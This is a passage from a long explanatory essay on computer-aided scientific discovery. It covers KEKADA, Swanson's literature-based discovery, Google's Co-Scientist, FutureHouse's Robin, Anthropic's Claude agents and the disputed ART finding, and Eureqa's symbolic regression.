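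Kocabas counts 64 rules, of which 31 would apply in any field and 33 concern biochemistry. One of the general rules makes the program drop a substance that costs too much to test. The simulation took about 100 decision steps, not counting repetitions. A person supplied the results of the experiments and, where the historical record gave no guidance, chose between alternative goals and methods. With small improvements, the program also reproduced Alexander Williamson's discovery that common ether contains two ethyl groups and Michael Faraday's discovery that magnetism can induce electricity. Those runs were shorter, but they are the best evidence that the rules did more than restate the steps Krebs took.

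In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Downes doubts that KEKADA describes Krebs's thinking at all. He points out that scientists keep notebooks to record results and procedures, and that a note made at the end of the day is a poor guide to what the scientist was thinking. KEKADA also simulates one mind, although for much of the time Henseleit did all the experiments and wrote all the notes while Krebs worked on theory. Downes adds that a finding becomes a discovery only when other scientists accept it, a process that none of Simon's programs includes.

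The point about Henseleit is convincing, though, as Downes concedes, a program with two interacting parts could answer it. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science considers the earliest models of discovery too simple to capture the essentials, and says the urea cycle was the first experimental discovery to be simulated in detail. It notes that Holmes, Simon and the historian Gerd Graßhoff each studied the case independently. KEKADA remains a plausible account of how a researcher could have discovered the cycle, though not a record of how Krebs actually did it.

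### Is there a logic of discovery?

An old argument about method lies behind these programs. In his *Novum Organum* of 1620, Francis Bacon proposed collecting instances of a phenomenon in tables and using rules to derive general laws from them, which would leave little to individual talent. Karl Popper thought this impossible. He argued that no number of observations can prove a general law but a single contrary one can refute it, so scientists make conjectures and try to refute them. In his view logic governs this testing, but the act of thinking of a theory seemed to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor be susceptible to it", in a passage that Downes quotes.

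Simon replied that thinking of a theory is a kind of problem solving. In 1958 he and his colleagues had already suggested that creative thought uses the same processes as ordinary thought, and differs only in how vague the problem is and how long the person is willing to persist with it. If discovery is a search, some ways of searching are better than others, and people can study them and recommend the good ones. Unlike a logic that guarantees true conclusions, even a good way of searching can fail, and Simon did not claim that BACON's rules were infallible.

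BACON is a good counterexample to the idea that nothing systematic can be said about how a law first comes to mind. A Popperian can still answer that each ratio or product it computes is a conjecture, and that checking whether the result is constant is an attempt to refute it. BACON would then be guessing very fast from a family of formulas that people chose for it. This answer has some merit, since the rule to multiply and divide doesn't come from the planetary data. But it also concedes much of the original idea, because the guesses now come from rules that anyone can inspect, and each guess depends on what the data showed at the previous step.

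The philosopher Donald Gillies partly sided with Francis Bacon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Method* (1996), he argued that machine-learning programs had made mechanical induction a reality, which counts against Popper's view that induction is a myth. But he also stressed that these programs need background knowledge and that they test and discard hypotheses as they go, which brings them closer to Popper's account of science.

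Coley and colleagues hold that when research is iterative, the two philosophies differ only in where a researcher enters the cycle. The BigTrak results fit this view well, since Experimenters started from observations and Theorists from hypotheses, and both groups found the rule. Neither philosophy explains where researchers get the quantities worth measuring or the terms in which to state a hypothesis.

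### The six questions

Langley, Simon and their colleagues chose BACON's problems from laws that scientists had already found. Users supplied the representation by naming the variables. BACON used rules for ratios, products and linear relations to generate candidate laws, then tested them against the data within a tolerance that the user set. The researchers judged the results valid by comparing them with textbooks. Scientists had established the importance of these laws long before BACON ran.

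## Hypotheses mined from published papers: Swanson, Co-Scientist and Robin

BACON could work only on columns of numbers that someone had prepared for it, but scientists report most of their findings in sentences and publish far more than any one person can read. *Literature-based discovery* is the search for new hypotheses in published work. It began in 1986 with Don Swanson, who was a mathematician and information scientist rather than a physician, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

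Researchers call Swanson's method the ABC model. Suppose some papers link A to B, others link B to C, and none link A to C. A link between A and C is then a new hypothesis, and both steps of the argument for it are already published. Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". They go unnoticed because specialists in A and specialists in C read different journals, so he looked for pairs of literatures that shared ideas but had no articles in common.

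### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten so much that blood stops flowing. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts how Swanson compared, by hand, the titles of papers on the syndrome with those of papers on dietary fish oil. Patients with Raynaud's tended to have high blood viscosity (thick, slow-flowing blood) and high platelet aggregation (the cell fragments that form clots stuck together easily). Fish oil contains eicosapentaenoic acid, which reduces both. Fish oil is A, viscosity and aggregation are two Bs, and Raynaud's is C, so the hypothesis is that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's.

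*Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeated the comparison by computer. The program removed any article that belonged to both literatures, then listed every one-word and two-word term in the remaining titles. It found 4,554 terms for Raynaud's and 1,059 for fish oil. The 27 terms in both lists included "blood viscosity", "platelet aggregation" and "vascular reactivity", all three of which Swanson had identified.

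The program produced a list of 27 terms, short enough for a person to read easily, only because someone had already specified fish oil. This is *closed discovery*, in which A and C are both given and the task is to find what connects them. *Open discovery* starts from C alone and has to find A as well, which is much harder.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), published three years after Swanson's paper, describes a trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. The researchers put the patients' hands in water at temperatures down to 10 degrees and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in one finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's,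 the form with no underlying disease, benefited. Five of the 11 such patients on fish oil had no attack at the six-week or 12-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

The result supports the hypothesis for some patients, but it is based on very few people. The trial's abstract gives the effects of omega-3 fatty acids on blood vessels as the reason for the study and does not mention Swanson, so his hypothesis may not have prompted the trial, even if it was right.

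### More candidates than anyone can test

Swanson later linked magnesium to migraine and, with Neil Smalheiser, the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin to Alzheimer's disease. He found his links by trial and error, choosing which connections to follow. A program that follows every connection produces far too many candidates. If a disease has 500 linking terms, and each also appears in papers on 200 other concepts, there are 100,000 paths from the disease to a possible treatment. Many paths lead to the same concept, but thousands of candidates would probably remain. The fish-oil trial took 17 weeks to test one. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) lists scalability first among the limitations of the ABC model.

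Researchers have therefore tried to filter and rank the candidates. Filtering removes linking terms that are too general to mean anything, such as "patients" or "treatment". A simple way to rank what is left, which *Finding New Connections between Concepts from Medline Database Incorporating Domain Knowledge* (2026) describes, is to count the links:

score(A) = the number of B terms whose literature also mentions A.

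Fish oil would score 3 if the only linking terms were viscosity, aggregation and vascular reactivity. This score favours concepts that appear everywhere. Aspirin, for example, would score well on almost any question about blood, but doctors would already think of it. Stegmann and Grohmann instead grouped terms that tend to occur together. *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* reports that they found the promising linking terms tended to be in groups whose terms were weakly connected to each other and to the rest of the field. Specialists can easily overlook such a group, which is presumably why its links are still unexploited.

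These scores don't show the direction of an effect. A treatment that thickened the blood would share just as many terms with Raynaud's as one that thinned it. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* gives Swanson's example backwards, with low viscosity in Raynaud's and high viscosity from fish oil, and a program that counts shared terms would produce the same output for either version. A system has to interpret whole sentences to get the direction right, which large language models made practical.

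### Co-Scientist

*Nature* published two such systems on 19 May 2026. One was Co-Scientist, by Juraj Gottweis and colleagues at Google. Its several agents run on Google's Gemini 2.0 model and have different jobs, and a supervising agent coordinates them. The agents can search the web, look up chemicals and proteins in databases, and run AlphaFold (Thakur, 2026, *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*). Co-Scientist works from papers in ordinary language, so nobody has to encode the field's knowledge for it, as chemists did for DENDRAL.

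A scientist types in a research goal, and the system then works in a cycle:

1. **Generate.** Agents search the literature and write hypotheses. The first are ready within about 15 minutes.
2. **Debate.** Other agents criticise the hypotheses and argue over which of the competing ones is better.
3. **Rank.** The system orders the hypotheses according to these comparisons.
4. **Refine.** Agents rewrite and improve the hypotheses over the following hours or days, and the new versions go through the same process.

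Another agent looks for recurring faults and reports them to the reviewing agents, and to the generating agents so that they avoid writing similar proposals. In Google's evaluations, which were also done by software, the hypotheses kept improving with more computing time. Only laboratory experiments could show whether the highest-ranked ones were true.

Google's researchers asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. According to *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*, human experts chose five of the 30 highest-ranked proposals for laboratory tests, and three of the five killed leukaemia cells. KIRA6, one of the compounds that Co-Scientist proposed, was most active against a leukaemia cell line called KG-1a and less active against two others. These results are early, since many substances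 that kill cancer cells in a dish turn out to be useless or harmful in patients.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term liver damage. His team had already chosen to study how drugs might act on epigenomic mechanisms, chemical changes that alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence. Experts selected three of Co-Scientist's 15 top-ranked proposals, and Peltz picked two other drugs. The team tested all five on liver organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of human liver cells. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs reduced fibrosis, but neither of Peltz's did. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the best, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91 per cent of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

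The comparison with Peltz is striking but covers only five drugs. If two of the five were going to work anyway, a random split into a group of three and a group of two would put both in the group of three 30 per cent of the time.

The third test concerned a question in bacterial genetics. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. The cf-PICIs make their own protein shells, but to enter a new cell they need the tail of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Each phage can infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs turn up in many species. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) found in the laboratory that this happens because the shells can attach to tails from phages of unrelated species.

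Before publishing this finding, the team put the puzzle to Co-Scientist, and its top-ranked hypothesis was the same explanation. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that validating a new hypothesis can take decades, so they used a question that had taken years to answer and whose answer was still unpublished.

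### Robin

The other system in *Nature* was Robin, by Ali Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Co-Scientist mainly produces hypotheses, while Robin also analyses the results of experiments and uses them to propose the next ones. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) motivate the system with delays in finding new uses for existing drugs. By 2010, researchers knew how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on cells. The same action protects hearing, but researchers discovered this only ten years later, by screening large numbers of drugs.

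The user gives Robin the name of a disease. In their 2025 preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues chose dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a leading cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test. Its top-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina. These cells take in and digest debris, a process called phagocytosis, and Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 existing drugs.

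To rank the drugs, Robin ran a tournament in which one language model judged what another had written. Thirty candidates make 435 possible pairs, from which the system drew 300 at random. For each pair, the judge picked the drug with the stronger scientific case. A standard statistical model, Bradley–Terry–Luce, then turned these verdicts into a ranking. It gives each drug i a strength s_i and assumes that

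probability that drug i beats drug j = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

The drugs are ranked by the strengths that best fit the 300 verdicts, so a drug gains more from beating a strong rival than a weak one. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the human experts' top ten, more than twice the number expected by chance. Some of this agreement arose because the researchers had used the experts' preferences to write the judge's instructions. When the judge saw the same pair again, it made the same choice 88 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the experts. Neither the judge's agreement with the experts nor its consistency measures how often a highly ranked drug works.

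The researchers tested the top five candidates on a line of human retinal cells, using beads that light up when a cell swallows them. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, but the beads were easier to get. Finch, the part of Robin that analyses data, wrote and ran code to measure the glow. One candidate, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It inhibits ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

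Robin then proposed measuring which genes were active in the treated cells. When the researchers did this, Finch found that Y-27632 had tripled the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. This is a plausible lead for dry AMD, but it does not prove how the drug works.

In the second round, the researchers tested ten more drugs that Robin proposed after analysing the first results. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, whereas a human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. The human analysis subtracted the background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues found that this signal was minimal, so subtracting it is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

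Ghareeb and colleagues also present ripasudil's advantage over Y-27632 as evidence that Robin improves its hypotheses from one round to the next. But they used 100 micromolar of ripasudil and 20 micromolar of Y-27632, and they acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. The later *Nature* paper has better evidence that the effect is real. Thakur reports that ripasudil also raised *ABCA1* activity and that Robin identified another candidate, KL001. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, add that the team validated its findings in primary human cells, which come directly from donors and behave more like living tissue than long-established cell lines do. Nobody has yet shown that either drug helps patients with dry AMD.

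People chose the disease, turned Robin's outlines into full protocols, ran every experiment and decided when to stop. They also told Finch what kind of analysis to perform, and its results depended heavily on how experts worded the instructions. The first version of Robin could call its tools in any order, but it nearly always used the same order, so the researchers replaced that version with a fixed sequence of steps.

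### Were the hypotheses already in the literature?

Critics have objected that some of these hypotheses were not new. Every ABC hypothesis follows to some extent from earlier papers, because the method combines them. A more useful test of novelty is Swanson's own, which is whether anyone had already published the link between A and C.

The liver study does badly on this test. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said in New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* that "there is nothing new here", because all the drugs were well established as treatments that reduce fibrosis. Google DeepMind partly concedes this in its account, which describes one of the drugs as linked to liver fibrosis in only a handful of papers. Peltz replied that Co-Scientist's choices worked and his did not, although his had more published evidence behind them.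 This is a reasonable defence of the system as a guide to which drugs to try, but not of the novelty of its hypotheses.

The bacterial case is closer to a discovery. Co-Scientist was given a 2023 paper by Penadés and colleagues on how these elements take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later learned that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist therefore had most of the answer and had to drop one restriction. New Scientist suggests that it may simply have overlooked the restriction that had held the researchers back.

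Penadés accepted that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and argued that assembling the bits was the achievement. His team had tried other AI systems, and none found the answer, even though some were given the paper that described it. That is a good reply to the idea that the answer was obvious from the 2023 paper, although newer systems might do better than those available in early 2025.

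Robin's main hypothesis passes Swanson's test, with ROCK inhibitors as A, phagocytosis by retinal cells as B and dry AMD as C. Some earlier papers had shown that ROCK inhibitors increase phagocytosis, and others that it is impaired in AMD. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's suggestion of Y-27632 to a single paper in its literature search. They acknowledge that other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina, but say Robin was the first to propose them for dry AMD because of their effect on phagocytosis. If so, this is the same kind of discovery as Swanson's, with the important difference that a machine chose B and found A.

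### Choosing which hits to report

A system that produces many hypotheses will get some right by luck, and a report that concentrates on those will make it look better than it is. In the leukaemia study, experts chose five of 30 proposals to test and three succeeded, so that success rate depends on the experts' choices as well as the system. Nobody knows how the other 25 would have done, or how many drugs chosen by experts without Co-Scientist would have killed the same cells.

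Robin's results raise a similar problem. The largest effect among ten drugs is likely to be partly luck, and will tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment. The preprint lists doses for 21 substances, but the two rounds in its main text account for only about 16. It also includes Robin's proposals for ten further diseases, without laboratory tests. Ghareeb's team partly answered the concern about luck with later experiments on ripasudil, because a chance effect would probably not have reappeared in different cells.

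Users of Co-Scientist have replied too. Peltz's team told PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that the data in their paper came from a single prompt, which rules out asking many times and keeping the best answer. The forum post *Sparks of original thought* quotes Penadés as saying that the system's other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. These replies make luck a less likely explanation, but they don't give a success rate. To estimate one, researchers would need to put many unpublished questions to the system and report every answer. Whoever writes the questions should also not know the answers, since knowing them can affect the wording.

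Such a study would be expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal", and each biomedical test as slow, costly and only partly informative. Language models rank hypotheses much better than counts of shared terms did, but a laboratory can still test only a handful of the hypotheses they produce.

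### The six questions

Swanson chose his own question, compared the titles himself and left the testing to doctors. With Co-Scientist and Robin, scientists chose the disease or puzzle, although Robin also chose which mechanism to study. The representation was the wording of earlier papers. Language models generated hypotheses and ranked them by scientific promise, and people decided which were worth testing and ran the laboratory experiments. Robin analysed the resulting data, but scientists checked its analysis and judged whether the results were valid.

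## The search of a genome database by Claude agents

Co-Scientist and Robin worked from findings that people had already written up. Discovery systems can also directly search the enormous collections of DNA sequences that nobody has read closely. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched such a collection and found an odd arrangement of DNA in viruses that, as far as the company knew, nobody had described. Within days a biologist in Copenhagen said that his team already knew about it but had not yet published.

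### How genome mining works

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of chemical letters called nucleotides, of which there are four kinds. Cells copy genes from DNA into a similar molecule, RNA, and use many of these copies as instructions for building proteins. A *reverse transcriptase* is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *CRISPR* is a defence that bacteria use against phages (short for bacteriophages). The bacterium keeps snippets of DNA from past infections in a stretch of its own DNA called an array, separated by identical short repeats. It copies the array into short RNAs, which guide a cutting protein to matching DNA. Biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guide RNAs.

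*Genome mining* is the search of sequence databases for genes that nobody has studied. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, researchers typically look for proteins with sequences very similar to that of a protein they already understand. A gene's position also gives clues, because bacterial genes that work together tend to sit side by side. The Institut Pasteur notes that groups of genes for fighting phages also gather in larger "defence islands", so an unknown gene in one of these islands is more likely to be a defence gene.

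A common way to score an unknown family of genes is to calculate what share of its members sit beside the gene for the enzyme of interest. If 150 of a family's 200 members do, the score is 75 per cent and the family probably works with the enzyme. If 300 of 10,000 do, the score is 3 per cent, and most of those 300 genes are probably there by chance.

Such searches can lead to surprising results. Feng Zhang's team at MIT searched for the part of Cas9, the best-known CRISPR cutting protein, that holds the RNA guide. This led them to an older kind of RNA-guided system, according to MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies*. But someone has to choose the feature before the search begins, much as BACON's users had to name its variables, and the search will miss anything unusual that lacks the feature.

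*Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes* (Sharifi and Ye, 2021) describes myRT, a program that sorts bacterial reverse transcriptases into classes and reports on the DNA around each one. A program that looks only at neighbouring genes will miss a run of repeats that contains no gene, and one that looks for CRISPR arrays may also miss it if the repeats are much further apart than CRISPR's.

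An expert reading the raw sequence might well spot the repeats, but there is too much of it to read. Spending one minute on the surroundings of each of 200,000 enzymes would take more than a year and a half of eight-hour working days.

### The run

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search, based on Anthropic's preprint. In one brief, the company's scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and the agents could add tasks. The search took 21.5 hours without human intervention and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write).

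The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Anthropic says the agents judged for themselves which candidates looked interesting. The shortlist therefore depended on the model's judgement of what would interest a biologist as well as on the scores.

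The most notable report came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether they matched any system biologists already knew, and looked for earlier papers about them. Only then did it file its report.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it and an array of 3 to 21 repeats that recur about every 200 nucleotides. The array contains no genes, and none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays are nearby. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so Anthropic claims only the array and the partner protein as new.

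The agents can't have read the DNA around every enzyme. They used 215.6 million tokens, or about 1,100 for each of the 200,000 clusters, and a long ART array alone has some 4,000 letters. They presumably read closely only where they had already noticed something, so another run might have missed ART or found something else. A general program for finding repeats could also have detected the array if someone had run it there. The agent contributed the decision to look at this stretch of DNA and to treat the repeats as worth following up.

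That decision probably owed a good deal to CRISPR. Anthropic's announcement recounts that biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat sequence in bacterial DNA. That story appears many times in any large collection of scientific text, so a model trained on such text would be more likely to report a reverse transcriptase next to a row of repeats. A closer precedent is *The Reverse Transcriptases Associated with CRISPR-Cas Systems* (Toro, Martínez-Abarca and González-Delgado, 2017), which examines CRISPR systems that carry their own reverse transcriptases. An anomaly unlike anything in the literature would be a harder test of whether agents can notice things they weren't told to look for.

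### What people did, and what the experiments showed

The first version of Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), said that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system. Anthropic also wrote that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Its technical report describes a larger human role. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that the report divides the project into a search that ran without human intervention and a later phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", which fits the technical report better than "autonomously".

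Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the array is copied into a set of distinct short RNAs. In other researchers' published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That is a lot for a stretch of DNA with no genes, which suggests that the RNAs have a function.

The experiments did not establish what ART does. The team has not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active or that it works on these RNAs. Anthropic compares ART with CRISPR because of the layout of the DNA and because the few known systems with the same set of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. No one has shown that ART edits genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are preliminary and don't explain how the system works.

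According to *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, most of the reverse transcriptases characterised in bacteria, apart from those that mainly copy themselves around the genome, protect the cell against phages. ART is found in phages, so that explanation doesn't directly apply, although a phage might use such a system against rival phages.

Anthropic posted the preprint on bioRxiv on 11 October 2026. Its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), still described the function as unknown when Anthropic last updated it on 28 October.

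### Was noticing the repeats the easy part?

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that spotting an odd group of genes and repeats is often easy, and that a real discovery means working out its function. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

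The history of CRISPR supports this. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported the repeats in *E. coli* in 1987, but experiments did not show that they belong to an immune system until 2007, and biologists took another five years to turn that system into a programmable cutting tool.

A more recent example shows how much a list of genes can leave out, even when it reveals that an enzyme has an unusual neighbour. *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA* (Wilkinson, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes DRT2, a bacterial defence system that includes a reverse transcriptase. The enzyme binds an RNA made from the DNA beside its own gene. When a phage infects the cell, the enzyme repeatedly copies one part of that RNA into DNA, producing a row of identical repeats. Together, the repeats form a working gene that was not in the genome before. The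 cell reads this gene and makes a toxic protein, which stops the infection but harms the cell.

Zhang, the senior author of that study, nevertheless called the ART finding "genuinely intriguing" after reviewing the preprint for Anthropic, and said it merited further investigation. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change, because an agent took a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. But he agrees that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

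In the terms of Sozou and colleagues' 2017 chapter, ART is a direct observation with no accompanying rule or theory. That is enough to call it a discovery if nobody had made the observation before. It is weak evidence that agents can do the part biologists find hard, since Anthropic has not reported that the agents worked out what any of the 19 candidates does.

Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are "really good at grunt work" if experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise probably mattered most in writing the brief and choosing which report to pursue. It is less relevant to how the agent found the repeats, since nobody was directing the search by then.

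### The claim from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and the team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," he said, but the team had not published any of this work.

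However, the team had shared its research with Claude, as Mestre says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republication of the New York Times story. According to Bot Mutiny, the team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Recul adds that Mestre's private Claude account contained dissertation drafts and his analyses of the enzymes. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

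Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway.

In October he told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding". But he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more likely that the search, which the company had presented as autonomous, relied on a good deal of existing knowledge and human direction.

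Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems", though he may have meant the enzymes rather than the whole arrangement. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

Mestre's results could have reached the search through training data or through people who had heard about them. The agent may also have found the repeats independently, because they are in DNA sequences that anyone searching the same data could have found. Its account of seeing the pattern and then counting the repeats fits an independent find but can't rule out an influence from training, since a model usually can't identify which texts shaped its responses.

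Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre's team first shared its results would be a better test. If the older model also found the array, a leak would not be needed to explain the discovery, but a failure would show little, because older models are generally less capable. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement about its training data or compare the preprint with Mestre's unreleased work. As of mid-October, the question of who found the array first was unresolved.

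### Novelty and credit when some of the knowledge is unpublished

Swanson considered a link new if nobody had already published it. ART appears to pass this test, since the agent searched the literature before filing its report and no critic has pointed to an earlier paper that describes the whole system. But a literature search can show only that a finding is unpublished. If Mestre is right, his laboratory already knew of the array, although the public and Anthropic did not.

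The bacterial puzzle that Penadés gave Co-Scientist worked as a test only because his team's answer was unpublished. The Copenhagen case shows a weakness in such tests. Scientists now use language models to write code and edit drafts, so an unpublished result may already be on an AI company's servers. A convincing test needs evidence that the answer was neither published nor in the model's training data.

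Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, but they sometimes credit unpublished work. In 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay that set out natural selection, Darwin's friends arranged for the Linnean Society to hear papers by both men. Darwin could show that he had reached the idea earlier because colleagues had seen an essay he wrote in 1844 and a letter from 1857. Dated drafts could support Mestre in the same way, if he released them and independent biologists found that they described the same array. That would show that his team found it independently and earlier, but not that Anthropic had used his work, which is a separate and more serious claim.

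Fast searches also make it riskier to delay publication. A team that notices something odd in public data may reasonably spend years finding out what it does before publishing. If a company can search the same data in a day and announce the oddity first, the team may lose credit for the observation while doing the more difficult work. Posting a short, dated preprint as soon as a pattern appears would protect the team's credit, but it would also tell competitors where to look. Anthropic's decision to announce ART before knowing its function likewise lets every other laboratory start on the question.

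### The six questions

Anthropic's scientists chose to look for new reverse transcriptase systems. Claude agents searched a database of DNA and protein sequences, a form of data biologists already used, in which similar proteins had already been grouped. The agents generated the candidates, made the first checks and decided which 19 findings deserved a report. Human scientists tested one candidate, ART, in the laboratory. Anthropic's team judged the result valid, but the preprint has not been peer reviewed, and biologists still disagree about how much ART matters.

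## Eureqa and AlphaEvolve: evolving equations and programs

The Claude agents that searched the genome database judged for themselves which findings looked interesting. In evolutionary computation, researchers make that judgement in advance by writing a fitness function, which scores each candidate. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University used a fitness function to find equations in recordings of moving objects, with a program they later released as Eureqa. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, use fitness functions to evolve computer programs.

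### Evolving a formula

*Genetic programming* is evolutionary computation in which the candidates are formulas or computer programs. The computer scientist John Koza popularised it in a 1992 book. The computer stores each formula as a tree. For 3x + sin(v), the plus sign is at the root, with 3x on one branch and sin(v) on the other. A *mutation* changes one element at random, such as the plus to a multiplication sign. *Crossover* combines parts of two formulas into a new one, so 3x + sin(v) and v² − 5 might produce 3x + v². Selection keeps the formulas that fit the data best, and the cycle repeats.

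Fitting equations to data in this way is known as symbolic regression. It searches for the form of an equation as well as the numbers in it, whereas ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a form someone has already chosen. BACON also searched for the form of a law, but it could use only products, ratios and linear relations. Eureqa could combine addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine in formulas of up to 128 elements, which allows roughly 10^108 formulas. It evolved 2,048 formulas at a time, in 32 separate groups that exchanged members every 1,000 generations so that they did not all become alike.

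*Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) traces the ancestry of one successful formula. The data came from an ellipse, so the right answer was y² + c·x², where c is a constant. The first ancestor was a random formula, x + x − c − y, which scored −1.42 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Many steps later, a crossover produced (x + y − sin x)·y + c·x², which scored −0.07. This does not look like the equation of an ellipse, but sin x is close to x when x is small, so the bracket is nearly equal to y. A mutation then replaced sin x with x, which made the bracket exactly y. Another mutation adjusted c, bringing the score to −0.005, and a final mutation simplified the formula to y² + c·x².

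A long enough formula can fit any data, including the noise. Eureqa therefore keeps the formula of each length that is most accurate on data the search did not use, and gives the user a list of about ten. As formulas get longer, accuracy tends to jump at a certain length and then barely improve. For a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), the jump came at 32 elements. Formulas almost twice as long were only marginally better, because their extra terms mostly compensated for noise. In all of Schmidt and Lipson's experiments, the formula at the jump was an exact law that physicists already knew.

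### Why Eureqa compares ratios of derivatives

Schmidt and Lipson were looking for conserved quantities, such as energy, which are combinations of the measured variables that stay constant while the variables change. Scoring candidates only by how little their values vary over the recording would reward formulas that are nearly constant for any data. For example, sin²(x) + cos²(x) always equals 1, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) always stays between 4.56 and 4.57. Evolution would soon fill the population with formulas like these, which have nothing to do with the moving object.

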